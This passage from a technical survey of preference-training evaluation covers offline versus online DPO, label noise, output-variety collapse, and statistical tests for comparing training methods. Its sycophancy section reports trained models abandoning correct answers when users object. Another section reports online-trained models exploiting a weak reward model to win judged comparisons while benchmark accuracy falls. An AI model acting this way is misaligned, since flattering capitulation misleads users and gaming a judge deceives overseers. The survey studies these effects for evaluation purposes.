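where $\hat p$ is the explicit model's probability that the chosen answer is better. With $\hat p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.8, so the language model learns to be less sure about this pair than ordinary DPO would make it.

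| Training, Pythia 2.8B | Average win rate | Reward gain over SFT | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 1.71 | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but it closed only half the gap in win rate and about a third of the gap in reward. The explicit model therefore seems to explain a substantial part of iterative DPO's advantage in this experiment, and fresh answers could explain much of the rest. This split is approximate because DP3O uses the model's probabilities while iterative DPO uses hard labels.

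### When offline training catches up

Liu and colleagues present the strongest evidence that fresh answers aren't always necessary. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with DPO, KTO and GRPO. With each loss, the online model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.3 to 1.6 times the offline model's. They then changed offline training in two ways. They updated the reference model after every step, so that it stayed one step behind the model in training, and they clipped each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 to limit its effect on the loss. With these changes, which they call "humanline", offline training matched online training for all three losses.

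They explain the changes with prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, but the experiments don't depend on that theory. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, and clipping closed the remaining gap. The difference in reference updates in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs is therefore a serious concern, because it could explain part of the apparent benefit of fresh answers.

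The offline data still had to suit the starting model. Results were much worse on the quarter of the data with the lowest average log-probability per token under that model, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that answers should be close to what the model would write. An evaluator can measure this average log-probability before training and should report it for every offline dataset.

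Offline GRPO with both humanline changes took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. In mathematics, the team tested infrequent sampling rather than fully offline training. Under ordinary GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that generated new answers only every 64 updates did significantly worse than an online one. With the humanline changes, both scored 59.3% on MATH500. The reference model had to be updated less often in these tests, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

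### When a weak labeller makes online training worse

Fresh answers are useful only to the extent that their labels are accurate. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment after randomly reversing some of the original labels.

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
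| 45% | 37.6 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

Iterative DPO kept its lead with 30% of labels reversed. At 45%, offline DPO learned almost nothing, winning 52% of comparisons with the SFT model. Iterative DPO won only 17%, so training had made it far worse. Random errors in the original labels had probably become consistent errors in the preference model. Each round would then have selected the answers that the preference model most overrated and trained the language model to produce more of them.

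A weak labeller can also make online training look successful. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small reward model labelled answers during online DPO and also judged the results. Some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their SFT versions while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over ten points. Comparing regimes with the training labeller as the judge would reward this failure. The labeller's accuracy should be measured on new answers from late in training, since Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the language model drifted.

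A weak labeller isn't always harmful in offline training. Afzali and colleagues trained small labellers on 30% of a dataset's human labels, then had them label the rest of the data. They weighted each pair by the labeller's confidence, so pairs it was unsure about had almost no effect. On average, larger models trained on these labels beat their SFT versions slightly more often than models trained on all the human labels did. The comparison is less exact because the SFT versions differed between the two groups, and the experiment didn't test whether confidence weighting would help online.

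### Whether the choice of pairs matters

Online training can produce many more pairs than a developer can afford to label, and Xiong and colleagues recommend, based on their theory, choosing those that reduce uncertainty the most. Oh and colleagues tested a method of this kind with a fixed labelling budget, on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The method selected the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

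Random selection generally matched active selection in win rate, and active selection took about 20 times as long per round. The main exception was Gemma 2B on harmlessness data, where some runs with random selection collapsed and average benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 to 12 points with two of the labellers. Active selection largely prevented this. The study covered only one selection method and had no offline runs, so it isn't evidence against the online advantage itself. But the results make clever selection an unlikely source of that advantage, and they are a good reason for evaluators to include random selection as a baseline.

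### A set of runs that separates the causes

Published gaps between offline and online training differ partly because the studies varied different factors. Four runs with the same loss, prompts and number of updates would separate the main causes.

| Run | What changes from the row above | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs with their original labels | | |
| Original pairs, labelled by a reward model trained on them | The labels | The effect of an explicit reward model |
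| Answers from the starting model, labelled by the same reward model | The answers | The benefit of data closer to the model |
| Answers from the current model, labelled by the same reward model | The timing of the answers | The benefit of refreshing them |

Tang and colleagues compared the first row with the last, while Lanchantin and colleagues compared the last two, so the gaps they report measure different things. To isolate the effect of timing, the evaluator should have the starting model write as many different answers as the online run will use, choose pairs by the same method, and give each run the same tuning budget. The evaluator should then repeat the last two runs with reference-model updates switched on in both.

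For each run, the report should give the curve of quality against KL divergence, the number of answers written, the number of labels bought and the total computing time. A developer who can't do all four runs should at least compare offline and online DPO and add the run that uses the starting model's answers. That run's answers can all be written in one batch before training. If its score is close to the online run's, generating new answers during training may not be worthwhile.

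## Checking for side effects on variety, flattery and other skills

Training on preference pairs can change behaviour that the pairs were not meant to affect. For example, one model lost mathematical skill after training on chat alone. An evaluator can find such side effects only by testing for things the data didn't target.

### Tracing a change to a training stage

The simplest design is to run the same tests on the pretrained model and on the checkpoints saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Comparing each checkpoint's results with the previous one's shows what changed at that stage. The Allen Institute for AI released all these checkpoints for Olmo 3, and three studies from 2026 used them to trace three different behaviours.

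This design shows when a behaviour changed but not why, because a new stage usually brings new data, a new loss and a new starting model at once. Once an evaluator knows which stage changed the behaviour, they should repeat that stage with only one of these altered, such as the same loss on different pairs.

### Measuring variety

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time is less useful for brainstorming and benefits less from repeated attempts at a hard problem. To measure variety, an evaluator has the model write several answers to each prompt at a fixed temperature and compares them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 16 answers per prompt and three main kinds of measure.

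The first, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), is the number of different sequences of one to five tokens across all the answers, divided by the number expected if tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary. The division is meant to correct for length.

Embedding distance uses another model to turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. For $K$ answers with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, it is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

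$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

A score of 0 means that the answers all have the same meaning, as far as the embedding model can tell.

Logical difference uses a classifier that estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. The score is 1 minus the average of P(implies) − P(contradicts). It is 0 if the answers all imply each other, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they mostly contradict each other.

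"The shop opens at nine" and "Doors are unlocked from 9 a.m." share few words but mean the same thing. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share a topic and almost all their words. Only the logical measure is likely to separate that second pair clearly.

| Measure | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | Rewording counts as variety; repetition within one answer lowers the score even if the answers differ; the length correction treats all tokens as equally likely |
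| Embedding distance | Errors and irrelevant text count as variety; a small but important difference, such as "not", may hardly register |
| Logical difference | The classifier learned from single sentences, so long answers have to be matched sentence by sentence; contradictions may be mere incoherence; it doesn't work for code |

The measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model uses varied wording for similar content. The base model may also have repeated text within its stories, which would have lowered its EAD.

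### Where Olmo 3's answers lose variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. They removed any written-out thinking before scoring, so the scores cover only final answers. The table gives changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
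|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed far more variety from the Instruct model than from the Think model, partly because the Think model had less variety before DPO. But that can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also removed a larger share of the Instruct model's variety, over a third compared with about a tenth for the Think model.

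The −38 for Instruct is measured against the base model, but Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The Instruct SFT stage therefore restored about 24 points, and DPO then removed nearly all of that recovery. Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery to a wider range of sources, since two models wrote the Think SFT answers and several wrote the Instruct ones. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in other ways. Evaluators should check which checkpoint each stage started from before attributing a loss or gain to it.

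Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, where losing it does no harm. When the team compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is based on very few problems, because the measure needs at least two correct answers to the same problem and the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts.

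Variety among correct answers has practical value. On algebra problems, a model trained only by reinforcement learning and the Think model with its thinking switched off each got about 49% right on a single attempt. The first model's correct answers were twice as varied as the second's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the first model's score by 15 points and the second's by seven.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that switching off the Think model's thinking raised embedding distance on summaries of Reddit posts from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This contradicts their claim that switching it off never restored variety. But the win rate against human-written summaries fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

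### Giving in to the user

Sycophantic agreement means abandoning a correct answer because the user objects to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested for it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all 49 models in the study could answer. After each answer, the user objected with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None of the messages suggested another answer. Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning.

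The preference pairs did not obviously encourage this. Only 4% had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The model did not wrongly give in to any of those corrections. A model judge found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones.

About half of the pairs were the strong-against-weak kind described earlier, with answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. GPT judged most of the rest, which had answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each source separately.

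| Training | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with labels swapped | 0.6% |

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. DPO therefore pushes the trained model towards whatever distinguishes the first model from the second. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers, while Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, abandoned 0.6%. The trained model shifted towards abandoning more correct answers, and its rate ended up well above both.

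Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. A high rate in the preferred teacher is not enough by itself to raise the student's rate. For example, OLMo 2 32B gave in 27.1% of the time and the 7B version 46.4%. Training a student to prefer the 32B model's answers over the 7B model's left its rate at 11.9%, about where it started.

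Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive a simple formula for traits that are visible in single answers. If a trait appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, the best guess of the label from that trait alone is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}.$$

If the preferred model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels, whatever the size of the dataset. With many models in the pool, such differences partly cancel, because the model that uses more bullet points doesn't always write the chosen answer. This doesn't happen if better answers also tend to have the trait. Blank and colleagues found that larger models were often more sycophantic, which may explain why the GPT-judged pairs also raised the rate of sycophancy.

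Using fixed pairs of models to write the answers can also limit gains in ordinary skills. Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on its original data, which came from many models, and its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When fixed pairs wrote the answers, the average fell by 0.1 points. Ettinger and colleagues had found the two kinds of data about equally good for Olmo 3, so the result may depend on the model being trained. Before training, an evaluator can check how well a small classifier predicts the labels from style features alone. This check wouldn't detect sycophancy, so the evaluator has to measure that in the teacher models.

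Swapping the labels isn't a good solution, because it reduced the model's MMLU accuracy from 56% to 39%. Part of the drop occurred because a fifth of the model's answers contained no readable choice.

The results also depend on the type of objection. When the user named a particular wrong option, the Olmo 3 SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%, so the rate had little room to rise. With Tülu 3 8B, training on Qwen pairs raised the rate from 11.4% to 27.0% when the user named no option, but lowered it from 71.4% to 59.7% when the user did. Blank and colleagues say that the choice of objections doesn't affect their findings, but the Tülu 3 result suggests that it can. A test should therefore include both types. It should also include questions that the model first gets wrong and the user corrects, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on the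 original test. Excessive praise, the everyday meaning of flattery, needs a separate test.

### What a preference for harmless options says about data and loss

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, looked for a subtler change. In each prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the message breaks off just before the result. A neutral predictor would give heads and tails equal probability. Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and varied which task came first and which side of the coin each was assigned, so that a preference for "heads" or for the first task would cancel out. The bias is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a bias of 0.40 means 70% for the harmless outcome and 30% for the harmful one.

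In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias was about 0.10 in the base model, hardly changed after SFT and rose to about 0.40 after DPO. In Olmo 3 32B Think, it stayed near the base model's level at every stage. Both models went through DPO, so the DPO loss alone can't produce the bias. Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data, because the Instruct pairs rank chat replies while the Think pairs contrast strong and weak reasoning.

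The two datasets have more in common than that description suggests. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Instruct pairs draw on the same pool of prompts as the Think pairs, but their answers were written without thinking, and GPT-judged and multi-turn pairs were added. The two SFT models also differed, so isolating the effect of the pairs would require training the Instruct SFT model on the Think pairs and the Think SFT model on the Instruct pairs.

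The sycophancy study provides stronger evidence because it changed one factor at a time. Blank and colleagues replaced DPO with six other contrastive losses, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, while keeping the same pairs, and found sycophancy rates of 32% to 45%, all at least as high as DPO's. When they kept the DPO loss and changed which models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 38.1%. Changing the source of the pairs can therefore remove this side effect, but switching to another contrastive loss is unlikely to. The type of loss still matters, since SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate only to 21.3%.

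### Scoring five qualities separately

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on five qualities in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, an EACL workshop paper. They trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with SFT on general instructions, then with PPO, DPO, ORPO or KTO on a mixture of general and safety preferences. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer.

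Conciseness means avoiding unnecessary detail. Proactivity means responding to a harmful request by explaining the danger or offering an alternative instead of only refusing. Variety combines the three kinds of measure described above. Each cell gives the score on familiar prompts, then on one set of unfamiliar ones, multiplied by 100. The printed scores for SFT's variety on unfamiliar prompts and DPO's safety on familiar ones don't match other figures in the paper, so the table uses the values those figures imply.

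| Method | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 → 60.5 | 86.0 → 60.2 | 61.2 → 48.7 | 53.9 → 9.9 | 46.9 → 52.6 |
| PPO | 77.6 → 58.9 | 95.9 → 86.2 | 62.1 → 56.1 | 67.2 → 46.1 | 48.0 → 53.6 |
| DPO | 76.5 → 66.2 | 98.6 → 91.7 | 43.1 → 25.6 | 94.0 → 63.2 | 47.4 → 52.2 |
| ORPO | 77.6 → 62.1 | 93.4 → 71.2 | 61.9 → 44.1 | 72.8 → 22.7 | 48.5 → 55.9 |
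| KTO | 79.7 → 66.9 | 98.0 → 80.3 | 40.1 → 31.9 | 86.3 → 36.8 | 45.9 → 50.0 |

On the unfamiliar prompts, the five scores average 60.2 for PPO and 59.8 for DPO, but the individual scores differ widely. DPO leads by 17 points on proactivity, seven on factuality and about six on safety, while PPO leads by 30 on conciseness. DPO's long answers raise its proactivity score and lower its conciseness score, so the most noticeable difference between the models largely cancels out in the average.

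The individual scores also obscure details. The safety score averages three rates, including how often the model answers harmless requests, so SFT's 60.2 makes it look safer than it was. The SFT model complied with 58% of the unfamiliar harmful requests, compared with 11% for DPO. On familiar prompts, DPO's variety score was slightly higher than SFT's. DPO produced more distinct word sequences, but its embedding distance was lower (0.246 against 0.258).

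In Janiak and colleagues' safety results, ORPO's gain over SFT was 7 points on familiar prompts and 11 on unfamiliar ones, so it carried over in full, though it was smaller than the other methods' gains. They conclude that ORPO generalises poorly because its score drops by 22 points on unfamiliar prompts, but SFT's score drops by 26.

The judge agreed with people on 98% of verdicts about safety, 85% about proactivity, 78% about factuality and only 63% about conciseness. These checks used answers from other models, including the judge itself. The ranking of the methods is less well supported than the framework, because the team tuned PPO's KL penalty to limit needless refusals but describes no comparable search for the other methods.

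### A short regression set

A regression set is a fixed group of tests that an evaluator reruns after every change to check that nothing has got worse. A small set can cover the side effects described here.

| Check | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 16 answers each to open-ended and checkable prompts | Lower embedding distance, especially among correct answers |
| Pressure | Objections to right and wrong answers, with and without a named alternative | The model abandons right answers or defends wrong ones |
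| Praise | Weak drafts, presented as the user's own or as a stranger's | Kinder verdicts on the user's own work |
| Safety | Harmful requests, and harmless ones with similar wording | Harmful help or needless refusals |
| Other skills | Short sets on mathematics, code, knowledge and checkable instructions | Lower accuracy |
| Length | Tokens per answer on all of the above | Longer answers with no gain in quality |

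A lower score doesn't always mean a skill has declined. On algebra problems from MATH, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Instruct model's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 51.4% after DPO, although Ettinger and colleagues had reported a large gain on MATH as a whole. Different prompts or ways of extracting the answer could explain the conflict, so the evaluator should read some failed answers before blaming the training. Reading a sample of ordinary answers is also worthwhile, because a fixed set of tests can only catch side effects that someone thought of.

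### Reporting trade-offs

The results should show quality and side effects side by side, with a separate row for each task. The next table does this for the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, using results from Karouzos and colleagues. Quality is accuracy on GSM8K and a judged win rate on the other three tasks. The win rate is against the base model for stories and against human-written summaries for the other two. Variety is embedding distance.

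| Task | Quality before → after DPO | Variety before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73 → 77 | 0.105 → 0.141 |
| Stories | 93.1 → 96.9 | 0.276 → 0.225 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 52.0 → 94.4 | 0.282 → 0.083 |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 72.2 → 70.4 | 0.268 → 0.202 |

DPO improved both quality and variety on GSM8K and slightly worsened both on Reddit summaries. On news summaries, it produced a very large gain in quality but removed most of the variety. Only the stories showed the moderate trade-off that averaging the rows would suggest for every task.

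The evaluator should decide before training how much loss is acceptable on each measure, to avoid explaining away bad results afterwards. One model is clearly better than another only if it is ahead on some measures and behind on none. Otherwise the choice depends on the use. A developer of a customer-service assistant may accept less varied answers but no rise in needless refusals, while the maker of a story-writing tool may accept more needless refusals to keep the answers varied. If the evaluator has to give a single score, they should publish the weights and the separate results with it, so that readers can apply their own weights.

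## Deciding whether a measured difference is real

A table of gains and losses is useful only if the same differences would appear when someone repeated the experiment. A score can change even if the training method doesn't, because of different test items, different sampled answers to the same items, or a different training seed. An evaluator has to measure these three effects separately because each needs its own remedy.

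### Three standard errors

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. Suppose a test has $n$ items, the model writes $K$ answers to each, and $x_i$ is the model's chance of getting item $i$ right. The table also accounts for variation between training seeds, with $S$ training runs whose true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$.

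| Source of noise | Standard error of the score | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)/n}$ | More items |
| Sampled answers | $\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}[x_i(1-x_i)]/(nK)}$ | More items, or more answers to each |
| Training seeds | $\sigma_{\text{seed}}/\sqrt{S}$ | More training runs |

If the errors are independent, their variances add. With one answer per item and an accuracy of $p$, the first two give a combined standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For example, a model that scores 84% on 1,319 items has a standard error of 1.0 point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

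Noise from sampling answers matters most on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, varied by up to 15 points between runs of the same model with different sampling seeds. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this noise, but Miller advises against doing so for that reason alone, because it changes the model being tested and can increase the noise from the choice of test items. For example, if the model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. If temperature 0 turns every chance above one half into certain success and every other one into certain failure, the variance triples to 1/4.

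Related items also contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the naive one, which treats the questions as unrelated. Calculating the standard error from whole groups of related items, such as all the questions on a passage, corrects for this.

Training seeds can matter more than either of the other sources. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran the same SFT on Greek reasoning three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The differences between recipes that they had been interpreting were all smaller than this 7.7-point range. DPO may be less sensitive to the seed. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), scores varied less between three seeds after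 DPO than after SFT on all three base models. But those scores measured agreement with a political party, so evaluators should measure seed noise on their own task.

### Paired tests

The simplest way to compare two scores is to divide their difference by $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, which gives $z$. If two models are equally good, $z$ falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

This unpaired test wastes information when both models answer the same items, because they tend to find the same ones hard. A paired test takes the difference $d_i$ between the two models' scores on each item and uses $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d_i)/n}$ as the standard error. For answers marked right or wrong, only the items on which the models disagree count. If model A alone is right on $W_A$ items and model B alone on $W_B$, then

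$$z \approx \frac{W_A - W_B}{\sqrt{W_A + W_B}}.$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models near 50% need to differ by 11 points to pass an unpaired test and by 8 to pass a paired one. If the evaluator also averages many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

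A significant paired test shows that two trained models differ, but not that the methods used to train them do. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance would explain. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the training with different seeds to make a claim about methods.

Repeated runs can be paired too. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) measured DPO's gain over SFT within each of five seeds, which cancels some of the random variation that the two stages share. Very few pairs can be enough if the gain is large and consistent. *PolicyLong* (2026), a study of training on long texts, found a gain of 1.67 points over three seed-matched pairs, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 2.14. Three pairs give a poor estimate of the spread, so a gain must exceed 4.3 standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96,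 to be significant at the 5% level. This gain was 15 standard errors. The interval covers only seed noise, because every run used the same test items.

### Eight methods at four sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* is a good paper to apply these tests to, because its conclusions are strong and it includes enough detail to check them. Xiaoyi Li, its author, used the OXRL framework to complete about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. One part of the study compared eight methods at up to four model sizes. Another compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds each.

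The preference pairs came from models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and SFT used the dataset's solutions. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model got right at temperature 0. It includes SGRPO, a version of GRPO, but omits two other versions that did much worse.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
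| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The ranking of methods almost completely reverses between 1.5B and 7B models. SimPO goes from last to first, SFT goes from first among the offline methods to last, and nine of the ten pairs of offline methods change order. Xiaoyi Li concludes that results on small models don't predict results on larger ones.

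#### Testing the leads at 7B

SimPO scores 85.82% and DPO 83.85%, a difference of 26 problems. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so $z$ is about 1.4, and two equally accurate methods would show a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. SimPO's lead over SFT is 9.4 points, with $z$ of about 6.

A paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the number of problems on which SimPO and DPO disagreed. With Wang's rule of thumb, $z$ is about 2, right at the threshold. More exactly, a lead of 26 problems passes the threshold if the models disagreed on at most 175. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each item as well as the averages.

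Neither test accounts for variation between training seeds, and because of a bug, the 7B runs can't show how large that variation is. The part of PyTorch that shuffles the training data uses a seed of 0 by default, and OXRL didn't pass on the seed chosen for each run. Every run of a method therefore used the data in the same order and usually produced an identical model. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds, and a standard deviation of exactly zero is a sign that something is broken.

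After fixing the bug, Xiaoyi Li retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The ranking held, but DPO's average was 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. For both methods, the original score was higher than any of the three new ones. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.7 points for DPO and SFT and 2.2 for SimPO. (The paper's own figures for these methods are about 18% lower because they divide by $S$ instead of $S-1$.)

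The 7B scores predate the fix, so each comes from a single run. If 7B runs vary as much as the new 1.5B runs, $z$ for SimPO's lead over DPO drops to about 0.8, even with a paired test, while $z$ for its lead over SFT is still about 3.7. These estimates are rough because three runs are too few to measure the spread well, and larger models may vary more or less than smaller ones.

Running several seeds doesn't remove the noise from test items. At 1.5B parameters, SGRPO leads SFT by 3.6 points over three seeds, which is nearly seven standard errors if seeds are the only source of noise. Using Wang's rule to include the noise from test items reduces the lead to about 2.5 standard errors.

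#### Strict and flexible scoring

Standard errors do not account for a change in the scoring rule. The scores above use strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it is in the required format. Flexible scoring also counts answers that appear elsewhere in the text. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring, so its strict score mostly measured formatting.

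| Method | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3B, SFT raised the strict score by seven points and lowered the flexible score by almost 19. These 3B scores also date from before the fix. At 7B, DPO ranks first under flexible scoring and SimPO ranks fourth, less than a point above SFT. SimPO's rise from last place to first therefore depends on the scoring rule.

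Flexible scoring isn't necessarily more accurate than strict scoring. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one, so the flexible rule must have missed some correct answers. It may have extracted a later number when the model kept writing after its answer. We can only tell which ranking is right by reading those answers.

One part of the reversal holds under both scoring rules. SFT beats DPO by about five points at 1.5B, while DPO beats SFT at 7B by 7.4 points with strict scoring and 4.7 with flexible scoring. Model size may not be the cause, because every method used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ at every size, and the 7B runs trained only small add-on weight matrices (LoRA). Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a rate 200 times as high for SFT with LoRA, though on different models. SFT barely changed the 7B model's strict score, so its learning rate may have been too low.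 SimPO used the same β as DPO, 0.1, although it usually needs a larger value.

### Nineteen comparisons with DPO

In the second part of the study, DPO averaged 49.8% over its five runs, and the 19 variants ranged from 38.2% for SimPO to 53.9% for ORPO. Xiaoyi Li tested each variant against DPO. ORPO's 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013, meaning a gap at least this large would arise 1.3% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

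That looks convincing until one counts the tests. If no variant differs from DPO and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} = 62\%,$$

provided that the tests are independent. These aren't quite, because all 19 use the same DPO runs. If those runs happened to be poor, every variant would look good.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0026 here. It works whether or not the tests are independent. Neither ORPO's difference from DPO nor DPO-Positive's 3.9-point lead (p = 0.019) meets the new threshold. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Holm's method, which relaxes the threshold slightly after each test that passes, gives the same result.

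#### Why this doesn't prove that the variants are equal

A test with few runs can easily miss a real difference. The 95% interval for ORPO's lead is about 1 to 7 points, and after the Bonferroni correction it widens to about −2 to +10. The data are therefore compatible with ORPO being slightly worse than DPO, or better by a margin large enough to matter. To show that two methods are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

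A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 26 seeds per method, not the five stated in the paper. With five seeds, the difference must be about two standard deviations to be detected with the same power, which is 4.6 points at DPO's level of variation. Correcting for 19 tests raises this to about eight points.

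The seed bug is another reason to doubt these tests. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, which suggests that the runs produced the same model. Identical models tested at temperature 0 should score almost the same, yet the paper reports a non-zero spread in accuracy for every method. The spread may therefore have a cause other than the seed noise assumed in the tests.

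The study's summary also gives the effect of the loss as about one point, but the variants' scores spanned 15.7 points. A fairer conclusion is that some losses did much worse than DPO at their default settings and none clearly did better. The study didn't tune each variant, so the poor results may be due to bad settings.

With enough runs, real effects can survive a much harsher correction. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained models with random rewards, applied Holm's method to 290 tests. Across 32 seeds, OLMo-2's score moved by an average of 12.6 points when the training inputs were formatted like the task and 1.1 points when they weren't. The formatted inputs caused the larger change for every seed, and this difference easily remained significant after the correction. They also produced large improvements in four of 32 runs, compared with none for the other inputs,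 but that difference was not significant after the correction. With five seeds, a two-sided test that considers only which of two paired runs changed more can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five agree.

### Why the gap disappears on MATH

At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five trained models are 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. Xiaoyi Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training.

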